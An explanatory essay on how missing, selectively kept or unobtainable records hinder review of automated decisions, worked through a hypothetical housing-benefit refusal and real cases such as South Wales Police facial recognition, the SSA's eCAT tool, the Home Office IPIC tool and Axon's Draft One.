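# Incomplete and Selective Records as a Limit on Reviewing Automated Decisions

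## What reviewing an automated decision requires

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who gets housing support, a loan, a visa or a job. When someone disputes one of these decisions, a reviewer has to work out how the organisation reached it and whether it acted properly. The reviewer almost never saw the decision being made, so they depend on what the organisation recorded at the time, what it has kept and what it will hand over. They cannot check parts of the decision that are missing from those records.

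*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines an *automated decision* as any decision about a person or organisation that involves an automated process, whether the software makes the decision itself or only produces information that a human decision-maker relies on. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies its higher standards only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The wider definition fits practice better, because officials formally make many of the decisions that people contest. For instance, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promises that its staff will always make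 the decisions on the selected cases.

In a similar hypothetical case, a city buys software that scores housing-benefit claims for risk. The software gives one claimant a high score, an official confirms the refusal of her claim, and eight months later she challenges the decision.

### Event logs and decision records

The city's system probably has an *event log*, a series of entries written automatically as it runs. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper on AI agents (software that carries out tasks in many steps), lists the minimum that each entry should contain. This includes an identifier, the type of event, who or what acted, the policy and its version, the time, a pointer to the previous entry, signatures, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes). Such an entry could show that a particular official confirmed the refusal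 at a particular minute under a particular version of the rules, but none of these fields records why the official agreed with the software.

To have an automated decision reviewed, a claimant needs a *decision record* for her own case: the inputs, the rule or model version, the output, what the human did, the grounds and the result. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome, but less often the step in between. By Brandes's test, a decision record is sufficient if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the result, see what it may be relied on for, re-derive it (or see exactly why nobody can) and challenge it. The content must also be true, and the reasons must date from the decision. Brandes had dataset labels and image releases in mind more than benefit claims, but the test applies to benefit claims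 without much difficulty.

Even a perfectly kept log can be inadequate for reviewing an automated decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that under the EU's AI Act, a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record events automatically and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have overseen the decision.

Automated decisions are hard to review partly because systems log events automatically, while an official's reasons are recorded only if the official writes them down. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automatic recording from procedures in which a person has to enter information, such as the reason for an action. In its survey of 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it still kept some records by hand.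 The respondents came from an online panel and mostly had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are a rough guide.

### Who reviews, and what they look at

The claimant reviews the decision first, when she reads the refusal letter and decides whether to challenge it. Her challenge may go to an internal reviewer, who is a colleague of the official and can change the result. An internal or external auditor checks whether the procedure works as the city intended. A regulator checks whether the procedure complies with the law that the regulator enforces, such as data protection law. A court rules on whether the city acted lawfully.

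Cobbe and colleagues describe all of these using Bovens's model of accountability, in which an actor owes an account to a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. An account that is good for one forum may not suit another. A court assigning liability, for example, needs different information from a claimant who wants to know whether somebody mistyped her rent.

Reviewers also differ in whether they examine one decision or the pattern across many. A perfect file on the claimant's refusal would not show whether the software scores disabled people too high. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) concerns a real housing-benefit algorithm. The DWP had justified its launch with a pilot in which two-thirds of "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. After the algorithm had been in use for three years, the campaign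 group obtained data from the department, and it reports that hundreds of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong were being reviewed every year. This is a campaigner's reading of the figures, but no claimant could have reached or refuted it from her own papers.

Records of many decisions can mislead even when every entry is correct. *R Bridges v CC South Wales* (2020), a Court of Appeal case, was a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. An officer had reviewed about a year of deployments and counted 290 alerts, 208 of them false. Men accounted for 124 of the false alerts and women for 84, and he saw no sign of bias. But his figures covered only people who had triggered an alert, and the police had deleted the data on everyone else almost at once.

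Comparing how often the software wrongly flags men and women requires knowing how many of each walked past the camera. Men had the higher rate of false alerts if fewer than about 148 men passed for every 100 women, and women had the higher rate if more did. Nobody could recover the ratio after the data were deleted. The court accepted that the deletion was a safeguard for the public, but held that the software might still have a built-in bias that somebody needed to test for.

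### The reviewability framework

The claimant and the auditor both depend on what Cobbe and colleagues call *reviewability*, meaning that the records of a decision process let an outsider assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. They derive the concept from English administrative law, under which courts supervise public bodies. A judge in such a case generally examines how the decision was made, not whether the outcome was right. The judge asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and actually made the decision instead of handing it to someone else. Answering these questions means looking back to well before the day of the decision, so the framework divides the process into four stages.

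*Commissioning* covers defining the problem, assessing the system's likely impact, and procurement. *Model building* covers collecting, cleaning and preparing the data, then training and testing the model. Choices at this stage can determine, for example, which measurable quantity stands in for what the organisation wants to know. *Decision-making* covers deployment, use and consequences. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of use must show what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. The fourth stage, *investigation*, consists of audits and disclosures, which need their own records, including who received what and when.

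The framework does not ask organisations to record everything at every stage. It makes four demands on the information.

- It must be relevant to the people to whom the organisation is likely to owe an account.
- It must be accurate, which Cobbe and colleagues break down into correct, complete and representative. The officer's count in South Wales was, as far as anyone showed, correct. It was not representative of the people the cameras had scanned. (Completeness is also a separate matter from integrity, which only means that nobody has altered or removed the entries since.)
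- It must be proportionate to the transparency that the situation calls for, since a full record of a benefits process is also a large store of private facts about poor people.
- The people who receive it must be able to understand it. An organisation can hide a decision inside ten thousand pages, on purpose or by accident.

These demands conflict, especially completeness and proportionality. The South Wales police had a decent privacy reason for the deletion that made it impossible to check their software from operational data. Cobbe and colleagues offer no formula for resolving such conflicts. They largely leave those responsible for a system to decide what is appropriate in context, with some role for oversight bodies. That is sensible as engineering advice, but it gives the organisation under review a large say in what its reviewers will later be able to see.

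### Why an account of the model is not enough

Much technical research on accountability has focused on explaining models, and a city might reasonably explain to its claimant that gaps in her address history raised her score. That explanation could be accurate and still miss the fault. A clerk may have entered her address wrongly, the city may have trained the software on past fraud investigations that concentrated on two neighbourhoods, or a manager may have told staff to confirm every high score. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start outside the model, in its purpose, the assumptions behind its design and use, and the people around it, and that technical components cannot provide enough information about the human ones. They add that explanations put the burden of understanding and contesting the system on the person whose claim was refused.

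For many legal questions, the reviewer does not need to examine the model's internal workings. To find out whether the city took irrelevant matters into account, Cobbe and colleagues would look at the factors the designers chose, the training data, the data entered for this claim, any inferences the software drew and the output the official relied on. This seems right for most cases, but an input that looks neutral can act as a proxy for something the city may not consider, as a postcode can for ethnicity, and a list of inputs will not show how much weight the model gives it. An analysis of the model would help in such cases, and the framework allows for one among the records of use.

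Another risk, which Cobbe and colleagues mention in a single sentence, is that incomplete records that show a problem may mislead reviewers about its source. In the housing case, suppose the city logs its software thoroughly but records almost nothing about what its officials do. A reviewer finds that nearly all refused claims had high scores and concludes that the software is too harsh. The city has it adjusted, but refusals hardly fall, because the cause was the manager's unrecorded instruction to confirm high scores without opening the claimant's documents.

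### Five defects in a record

Evidence can fail a reviewer in five ways, and they call for different repairs.

Some of the information a reviewer needs was never recorded, often because nobody thought it mattered, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that 25 online platforms had published after restricting content or accounts, and 18 of them had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Only 15% of the practitioners whom Chappidi and colleagues surveyed agreed that their organisation was failing to record something it should or would prefer to record, though this figure could understate the gaps if the practitioners did not know what a reviewer would later ask for.

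Some of it was *recorded selectively*, meaning that the chance that an event was recorded depended on its outcome, the kind of case or the interests of the person recording it. The South Wales alerts are an example.

Other evidence was *recorded inconsistently*. The platforms in Brandes's sample submit their statements to one European database in the same documented format, but Brandes notes that studies of the database report large differences in what platforms submit. Comparisons between platforms therefore partly reflect differences in how they fill in the form.

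Records may have been altered or lost. One respondent told Chappidi and colleagues that people had changed information en masse to fit their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

Finally, a record may be *held but not obtainable*. A tenant in New South Wales asked how software had calculated her rental subsidy. The NSW Information and Privacy Commission's *Case Summary on Automated decision making and access to information* reports that the housing department said its contractor held the algorithm, specification and source code, and that these were the contractor's intellectual property. A tribunal upheld the refusal in 2022. The tribunal reasoned that a department with access to the algorithm might no longer need the contractor, according to Holding Redlich's *NSW government bulletin* (2022), a law firm's digest. The department that set the subsidy therefore could not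 itself demand to see how the software had calculated it.

These defects can be hard to tell apart from outside. The platforms in Brandes's sample may have fuller reasons in their internal files, in which case the problem is that the public cannot see them. When the city tells the claimant that it has no note of the official's grounds, she cannot know whether the official never wrote one, a migration to a new system deleted it, or it is stored on the supplier's server.

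### What the claimant and her reviewer need to see

In eight months, the city could have updated the software, changed its instructions and moved the official to another post. Most of what the claimant needs concerns her own claim, but a reviewer also has to look at the system behind the refusal and at other people's claims.

| What they need to see | What it would settle | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
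| The claim as she sent it, and the data as the software received it | Whether a typing error or an out-of-date entry produced the score | City |
| The model version and risk threshold in force that day | Whether a replay (running the decision again from stored inputs and versions) gives the same score | Supplier |
| The score, and the screen on which the official saw it | What the official knew, and how the display presented the risk | City or supplier |
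| The official's actions, and the grounds written at the time | Whether a person weighed the claim or only approved the score | City |
| The instructions and training that officials had that month | Whether an override, a decision against the software's recommendation, was a real option | City |
| The refusal letter, and what followed from it | What the city told her, and what the refusal set in motion | City |
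| The impact assessment and the supply contract | Whether the city considered the risks, and whether it can demand the supplier's records | City |
| The training data and test results | Whether anyone checked for errors that fall on particular groups | Supplier |
| All scored claims from the period, granted and refused, with later corrections | Whether her refusal is a one-off or part of a pattern | City |

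The claimant may not get to see all of this material herself. Other claimants' files are private, and a benefits authority will want to keep some of its risk criteria from people who might use them to cheat. IBTimes UK reports that the DWP makes this argument about its Universal Credit model. An auditor or a court might see the same material in confidence, if somebody recorded it and still has it.

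## Where evidence goes missing between application and outcome

The city could have lost evidence at any step in handling the claimant's application. Suppose first that it lost nothing and that its decision record for her claim looked like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as submitted | Form and tenancy agreement, received 24 February; three addresses in five years, including 14B Mill Road |
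| Data as scored | Four addresses, after a match against the January edition of the city's address register |
| Versions | Risk model 3.2; data-preparation code 1.9 |
| Score | 74 out of 100 |
| Threshold | High risk from 70 |
| Screen | Red banner, "High risk: address history"; buttons for "Confirm refusal" and "Refer to manager"; documents two clicks away |
| Official's action | Opened the claim at 10:41 on 3 March, opened no documents, confirmed the refusal at 10:43 |
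| Grounds | "Could not confirm residence at Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" |
| Notice | Letter of 4 March: "You have not shown where you live" |
| Later events | 19 June: city merged two register entries for the same Mill Road flat |

A reviewer with this record could find the fault in a few minutes. The register listed one flat twice, as 14B Mill Road and as Flat 2, 14 Mill Road. The software counted it as two addresses, and each address adds eight points. With three addresses, the claimant would have scored 66 and the software would not have proposed a refusal. The official refused her because she had not proved that she had lived at an address, but she had never given that address.

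Few real files are this complete. Removing any single field changes what the reviewer can work out.

### From the form to the score

A city can lose the claim as originally submitted when a clerk types a paper form into the system and someone shreds the paper, or when a web form writes straight into a database that other programs later edit. If the file then contains four addresses, nobody can tell whether the claimant listed four, the clerk entered one twice or the software added one. Cobbe and colleagues list manual data entry among the things organisations will often need to document. The claimant could supply the missing record herself if she kept a copy of the form, but someone who has moved three times in five years may well not have one.

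If the record instead keeps the form but lacks the data as scored, the reviewer sees three correct addresses and a score of 74, and will probably conclude that the model penalizes people who move, when the fault was in the address matching. Data preparation is easily left out of a record because it happens between systems, often in a script that overwrites the previous night's output. Cobbe and colleagues, describing how developers build models, draw attention to choices such as how to fill in missing values and change the format of data. Similar operations run on every live claim. If the claimant had left her income blank and the software had filled in the average for her district, a reviewer would need to know that the city had guessed the figure.

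Without a record of the software version, the reviewer does not know which rules the software applied. Developers usually record which model they released on which day, but they do so in their release notes, not in the claim file. A reviewer can often match the two by date. This fails if the city gave the new version to some offices before others, or ran two versions side by side to compare them.

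The score itself can go missing because the official doesn't need it. Many systems need only pass on the label "high", and if the city stores only that label, nobody can tell whether the claimant was four points over the threshold or twenty-five. This matters here because one duplicate address adds eight points, which could have pushed a claimant with a score of 74 over the threshold, but not one with a score of 95.

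A score is also of little use without its threshold, since 74 counts as high only if the threshold is 74 or lower. Thresholds are especially easy to lose because a manager can often change them without a new software release. A city can therefore keep a careful list of model versions and still not know what the threshold was in March.

### From the score to the letter

Cobbe and colleagues want records of what information the system presents to its users and how. Organisations are more likely to store the data behind a screen than a record of what the screen looked like. The layout changes with new releases, and two officials with different permissions may see different pages on the same day. If the city has not kept the layout, a reviewer cannot know that the banner was red or that the tenancy agreement was two clicks away. Without those details, the reviewer cannot judge whether the official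 had a fair chance of noticing that the address on the screen differed from the one on the form.

A system that keeps minimal records stores only a status and a user number for the official's action, such as "refused, user 417". Systems tend to log changes to a file more thoroughly than views of it, so an official who spent half an hour reading the tenancy agreement can leave the same entry as one who clicked the button immediately. A log of opened documents would distinguish the two in most cases, though an official can open a document without reading it, or read a paper copy that the system has no record of.

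Without the recorded grounds, the reviewer has only a refusal, a score and an inference that the score led to the refusal. The city can ask the official to explain now, but the official will be doing so eight months after the decision and knowing that someone has complained. Some software also requires a written reason only when an official overrides it, so officials who agree with it leave no record of their grounds.

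The exact wording of the notice can be lost even though the city sent it to the claimant. The city may have recorded only that it sent standard letter R7, and if someone has since reworded R7, reprinting it would produce a text that she never received. Her actual letter stated that she had not shown where she lived, which would have led her to look for rent receipts when the mistake was in the city's own register. A reviewer needs that wording to judge whether she had a fair chance to challenge the decision.

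Corrections can destroy evidence too. When the city merged the two Mill Road entries in June, it may have overwritten them. If so, the reviewer who compares the claimant's form with the register in November finds that they agree and cannot see where a fourth address could have come from. Databases can avoid this by recording both when each fact was true in the world and when the database held it. To explain the score, a reviewer needs to know that the register listed the flat as two between January and June, even though it was always one.

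Cobbe and colleagues add that the cascading consequences of decisions also need records. A refusal might lead to rent arrears, and the arrears to a notice from the landlord. The city can correct the register and even reverse the refusal without anyone finding the mistake's other effects.

Sometimes an agency retires an entire record system. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits, told its staff that it had retired a case-tracking website on 26 September 2025. Technicians had used the site every day to look up pending appeals. The agency told staff where to find the information the site used to hold and gave them a temporary workaround for tracking some of the cases in which judges had reversed its decisions. The agency may not have lost any records, but a reviewer now has to know that the old system existed and which replacement to search.

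### Replaying the decision

To replay the decision, a reviewer needs much more than the claimant's form. Under model 3.2, everything on the form apart from her addresses was worth 42 points, so her score was 42 + 8*n*, where *n* is the number of addresses. Suppose that in August the city adopted model 4.0, which scores the same claim as 50 + 6*n*, and raised the threshold to 75. The result of the replay depends on which model version, threshold and address count the reviewer has.

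| Address register | Model | Threshold | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.2 | 70 | 74 | High risk |
| Current | 3.2 | 70 | 66 | Not high risk |
| January | 3.2 | 75 | 74 | Not high risk |
| January | 4.0 | 70 | 74 | High risk |
| Current | 4.0 | 75 | 68 | Not high risk |

A reviewer who has only the form and the city's current system gets the result in the last row, which shows that the software would not flag the claimant today but not why. If the difference comes from the register, the city had a fact about her wrong in March, which is a strong ground for reversing the refusal. If it comes from the threshold, the city has decided to check fewer people, and the flag may have been proper under the rules at the time.

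A matching score can also mislead. Model 4.0 happens to give 74 for four addresses, so a reviewer who ran the January data through the wrong model would get the original score and might think they had confirmed the version.

The data-preparation code belongs on the list for the same reason as the register. A new matching rule could have removed the duplicate address without anyone editing the register. If the city has deleted the old model, it might try to rebuild it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the training method, its settings and the approaches that developers tried and discarded, which they think would allow some reconstruction. These records are a weak substitute for the model file because training often involves random choices. Repeating it on the same data may produce a slightly different model, and a small difference could change the result for a claimant who was only four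 points over the threshold.

Even a perfect replay confirms only that the software did what its developers and data made it do. The replay in the first row of the table reproduces the 74 exactly, including the duplicate address, but it does not show that the score was right or that the official looked at it.

Generative models make replay harder. Suppose the city also used a language model to summarise the tenancy agreement for the official. To reproduce the summary, a reviewer would need the agreement, the model version, the settings and the whole prompt, including standing instructions that the city or its supplier wrote and the official never saw. Changing one line of those instructions can alter the summary as much as changing the model can.

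Even with all of that, the reviewer might get a different summary. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on identical inputs can therefore differ by design. Developers can make the software always pick the most likely token, but this does not remove every difference.

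The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers matters: in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A company that runs a language model for many customers processes their requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The effect is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text may then differ. Engineers can keep the order of the additions the same for every batch size, though this usually makes the model slower. A city that buys the model as a service cannot do this itself, and it will not know how many other requests shared the server with its own.

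For generated text, nothing replaces a copy of what the official saw. Suppose the summary wrongly described the tenancy agreement as unsigned, and the city did not keep that summary. A reviewer could run the model a hundred times and find the mistake in seven of the summaries. The reviewer would then know roughly how often the model makes this mistake, but not whether the official had read one of the bad summaries.

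### Evidence that the supplier holds

As the software's deployer, the city has to answer for the refusal, but much of the evidence about the score may belong to the provider, a supplier that runs the scoring service on its own servers. The city sends a claim and gets a number back. Unless it has arranged otherwise, it may have only the claim and the number, while the provider holds the model version, the prepared data and the logs. The New South Wales housing department that could not demand its contractor's algorithm was in this position.

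Some of this evidence can disappear without anyone meaning to hide it. A supplier that uses its logs only to find faults has no reason to keep them for more than a few weeks, but the claimant took eight months to challenge her refusal. A supplier may also update its service for all its customers at once. If the contract names a product but no version, the update does not breach it, and the city may not notice that its March and August scores came from different models.

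The chain can involve more than two organizations. A supplier that offers document summaries may rent the language model from another company, which may replace the model without changing its name. The supplier could then sincerely assure the city that nothing had changed.

To address this at the procurement stage, Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping the contract, the tender documents, the design specification and the tests the product had to pass. They also want a way to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. For a bought-in software package, they would add the version, the documentation and any limits on its use, and for a service, the agreements on audit and inspection. This is good advice, but a supplier can only provide information it still has. To answer a challenge after eight months, a city also needs a contract that sets how long the supplier keeps its logs and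 preferably requires it to announce changes to the model.

Even two complete sets of records can be useless if nobody can match them. For example, a city may file a claim under its own reference number while its supplier files the scoring request under another. If the city never stored the supplier's number, someone has to match the entries by time, which may not work if a busy service scored several claims in the same second. The problem is worse with AI agents, because one task can run through several organisations' systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that such a task needs identifiers that work across all the systems, and a named owner for corrections.

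### Options that the software never offers

The official who refused the claim had two buttons on the screen, "Confirm refusal" and "Refer to manager". The screen had no button for asking the claimant to explain the Mill Road address, although one phone call would have solved the problem. If the city has not kept a record of the screen, the file shows only that an official confirmed a refusal, and a reader will naturally assume that the official considered the alternatives and rejected them.

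Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, an opinion piece by a data scientist, argues that a mandatory tool can distort review by the courts if it leaves out a line of reasoning that the law allows. That reasoning never enters the file, so a judge has no cause to ask why it is missing. His clearest example is a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to assess whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could make, and Talbert cites a study estimating that releases fell by half. Someone reading a single file from after the change would find no recommendation to release, and could easily mistake its absence for a finding about the detainee.

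His other example is the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, which the SSA began to roll out nationally in December 2009. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), examiners used it to work through the agency's rules for deciding whether someone is disabled, and it produced a written explanation of each decision. Their answers determined which questions came next. If an examiner entered that a claimant was working, for example, the tool displayed a series of questions about the work. A wrong answer early on could therefore lead an examiner to complete the whole form without seeing the important questions. Users wanted the software to warn them about contradictory answers, such as marking someone as working in one section and as not working in another.

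Talbert argues that eCAT also shaped policy. He cites an agency message about version 9.0, which stopped examiners from inadvertently using the agency's Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency made this change in the software without changing the regulation. This example is weaker than the detention one because the block could have brought examiners back to what the regulation already required, and Talbert does not describe any claimant who lost a valid argument because of it. He is right, though, that claimants could not learn of the block from the explanation in their files.

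The Inspector General found a different problem, which complicates Talbert's picture of software directing how officials reason. One state agency had introduced eCAT in four offices, but the eCAT team had trained only one of them. The untrained offices reported that most of their examiners decided the claim without the tool, then filled it in to match. As a result, the explanations did not always contain the full reasons for the decision. In those offices, the software had little influence on how examiners reasoned and mainly affected what they wrote afterwards. An appeal judge would have had trouble telling such an explanation from one that an examiner had built up step by step.

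Still, eCAT seems to have improved the files overall. *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) reviewed 500 claims that examiners had decided without a doctor's sign-off, checking whether the files addressed four policy issues where they were relevant. It found 11 instances of an unaddressed issue, all in the 134 claims decided without eCAT and none in the 366 decided with it. The review checked only whether a file addressed an issue, not whether the examiner had got it right.

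The inspectors also surveyed 75 judges and legal advisers who had decided appeals. Of the 52 who replied, 36 said eCAT's explanations were sufficient and another seven said they sometimes were. These answers are encouraging about the steps examiners took, which the question was about. They have little bearing on Talbert's worry, since a judge can follow every recorded step without noticing that the software left one out.

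The same review found appeal decisions in which judges wrote that the file contained no opinion from the state agency's medical consultant, although eCAT's explanation contained one. The inspectors thought some judges might not have known the document well enough to look there. In those cases the agency had recorded, kept and handed over the evidence, but the judge missed it.

Talbert writes about eCAT in the present tense, but the agency has replaced it. According to a September 2024 note on the Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, eCAT no longer exists. The message itself, from 2019, explains where examiners should record information in the new system. In eCAT, for instance, they had to use the section that produced the explanation to document each step in assessing whether a claimant's skills would transfer to other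 work. In DCPS, that assessment goes into the case notes. Anyone comparing an old claim with a new one without knowing this might mistake an empty section for a missing assessment.

Australia's aged-care Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine what subsidised care an older person can get. iTnews reported in July 2026 that assessors could not override it. The number of overrides would therefore be zero however often assessors disagreed with the tool. A reviewer could learn of their disagreement only if they had recorded it somewhere else.

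### Debugging traces and complaints

Software teams often keep detailed traces to find out why a program failed. For the claimant's refusal, a trace might show that the city's system called the scoring service, waited 212 milliseconds and received a score of 74. An engineer could use that to rule out a crash. But the claimant wants to know who decided that a high score could justify a refusal, whether the official had the power to decide otherwise, and who can put it right. Engineers don't need this information to diagnose a crash, so nobody designs the trace to include it.

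Shi and DiFranzo found a similar imbalance in public material about AI agents. They examined 63 items, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Traces or monitoring were clearly present in 37 items, but only 17 clearly set out the limits of the agent's authority. Just one clearly described a way for people to challenge what an agent had done, and it was a general proposal for designing contestable AI, not an account of a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can record that an agent sent a message without recording which request authorised that recipient, which policy permitted the message or who can retract it.

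The numbers should be treated with caution because one person did the coding, with no second coder to check it, and the sample deliberately favoured items with a lot of technical detail. The study also covers only what developers and researchers have published, and a company may have a good complaints procedure that it doesn't mention in a paper about how its agent edits code. Even so, Shi and DiFranzo's explanation is plausible: developers keep traces to reproduce failures and score performance, and a trace can be complete for those purposes while lacking what a complainant needs. To limit who sees private data, Shi and DiFranzo would give developers, auditors and affected people different views of one record, under the same identifier.

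Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, describes a prototype that chooses between several permitted ways of carrying out a request and stores a "decision artefact", a record designed for review that explains the choice. He compared this artefact with the log of an admission controller, a program that receives one proposed change to a computer system and allows or rejects it. For ten decisions, he tried to answer six questions an auditor might ask, using each record alone.

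Both the log and the artefact showed whether the system had admitted the request and the reasons for any rejections. Only the artefact also showed which option the system had chosen, what else it had considered, and whether an acceptable alternative had existed, and only the artefact contained enough information to derive the choice again. The artefact therefore scored six out of six and the log two.

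Chernov's test is small, and he ran it on his own system with questions he chose. Several of the questions concern alternatives, which, as he points out, an admission controller never receives. The comparison is still useful for the housing case, because a file that contains only "refused, score 74" is much like the admission log. That file doesn't show whether the official could have asked for more documents or paid part of the claim.

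The sixth question is the closest the test comes to a replay, and Chernov's method succeeded for all ten decisions. But it repeated only the last step, picking the highest-ranked option among those the record listed as having passed the policy checks. It did not rerun the checks, so the equivalent in the claimant's case would be confirming that 74 is more than 70.

Chernov acknowledges the gaps in his sample artefact. It gives the request's reference number but not its details, and it contains nothing about the circumstances at the time. The policy version appears only in the text of a rejection message, so a policy that rejected nothing might leave no record of its version. An artefact with the same gaps could show the claimant clearly how the city got from a high score to a refusal, but she still couldn't find out where the fourth address came from.

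## Recording that depends on the outcome or on the person recording

Missing records are a harder problem for reviewers when the chance that something is recorded depends on the decision itself. This happens when a rule requires a record for some outcomes and not for others. It can also happen when software saves one version of a document and discards another, or when a person or company chooses what to enter. By contrast, if a disk failure destroyed half of the city's decision records, the surviving half would still give a fair picture of how officials decide, because the failure had nothing to do with what the files contained.

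### Reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it

Officials using the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained training materials for the tool. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC is part of a programme of business rules. Each rule includes or excludes cases under certain conditions and recommends which immigration action officials could consider next. Privacy International reports that the recommendations concern deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay.

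The evidence in Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* comes from documents, including an impact assessment, a training guide, and reference manuals for caseworkers and managers, several of them redacted. These are good evidence of how the Home Office told its staff to use the tool, but weaker evidence of what staff do. For example, some caseworkers may write down why they accepted a recommendation even though nobody requires it.

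Suppose a tool of this kind recommends action in 1,000 cases, and officials, who must explain only their rejections, accept 900 and reject 100. In 40 of the 100 explanations, the official mentions a medical condition that the software overlooked. This suggests a good reason for the rule, since explanations of rejections help managers find faults in the software. Having to write one also discourages officials from rejecting recommendations on a whim. But without explanations for the accepted cases, the number of them with an overlooked medical condition could be anything from none to 900.

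| What a reviewer wants to know | The 100 rejected cases | The 900 accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who responded, and when | Available if the system logs it | Available if the system logs it |
| Whether the official read the file | Often clear from the explanation | At best a log of the documents they opened |
| What decided the matter for them | The explanation, if it is honest | Unknown |
| Whether they had doubts | Yes, and what the doubts were | Unknown |
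| Whether the recommendation was right | The reviewer can check the explanation against the file | The reviewer has to decide the case again |

Deciding a sample of the accepted cases again would be worthwhile because it would find people whom the software had wrongly picked out, which is what matters most to them. It would not show whether the official had exercised any judgement, which English courts ask about. An official who accepts a deportation recommendation because they dislike the person's nationality leaves the same entry as a careful colleague who accepts one. If the same official rejected a recommendation to deport someone for an equally bad reason, they would have to write something down.

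The rule can also change what officials decide. Privacy International argues that the design pushes them towards accepting. Suppose that rejecting a recommendation takes ten minutes of writing and accepting takes one click, and that in 30 of the 900 accepted cases the official had mild doubts but accepted only to avoid the writing. Without the writing, officials would have rejected 13% of the recommendations instead of 10%. The file then understates how often they disagreed with the software and contains only doubts strong enough to be worth the effort.

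How much the missing explanations matter depends on what happens after an official accepts a recommendation. The Home Office says the tool saves staff from searching for the next case, so that they can spend the time on casework. If accepting a recommendation only opens a case, and the official later writes a full decision, that decision may well include the grounds. If the official treats the recommendation as settling the matter, nobody has recorded any grounds. The Home Office maintains that a human remains responsible for every decision, but a reviewer would most want to check this in the accepted cases.

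A reviewer who looks only at officials' responses also misses everyone the rules did not select, because the software made no recommendation about them for an official to accept or reject.

In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the regulator about the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data through IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in reviewing electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on using the algorithms unlawfully.

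### A first draft that disappeared

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, investigated the program in 2025 and found that Draft One fed the audio from an officer's camera to a variant of ChatGPT, which wrote a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edited the text, signed a statement that they had reviewed it, and pasted it into the report. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

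EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. Suppose the final report states that he agreed to a search. The recording still exists, so a reviewer can listen to it and find the mistake. But without the program's draft, the reviewer cannot tell whether the program misread the "yeah" or the officer added the false sentence. The difference matters because a program may have made the same mistake in other reports, while a false sentence added by the officer raises the question of whether he lied.

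Axon has given several reasons for not keeping the draft. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who told a roundtable that this was "by design" because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, a company spokesperson said that Draft One mirrored the existing process, in which police save only the final, approved report. Another Axon manager said that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft.

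The comparison with a word processor is fair for drafts the officer writes alone, since every word in them comes from the officer. EFF objects that Draft One involves two parties, Axon and the officer, and that the draft and the edited report are two records. This seems right, because the first draft is mainly useful for showing which words came from the software and which from the officer.

Even finding the reports that Draft One had helped to write was difficult. EFF found that the audit logs showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but little else. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of such reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 because it required a disclosure in every report and could search for the words "Draft One". When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to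 answer a journalist's request, a representative of Axon, which sells Draft One, told them that the company tracked internally which reports used it, and exported the data for them.

California then changed what the police have to keep through Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, a police agency that uses AI to write a report must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify who used the AI and any footage they used. The report must also name the program and state prominently that it was written fully or partly with AI.

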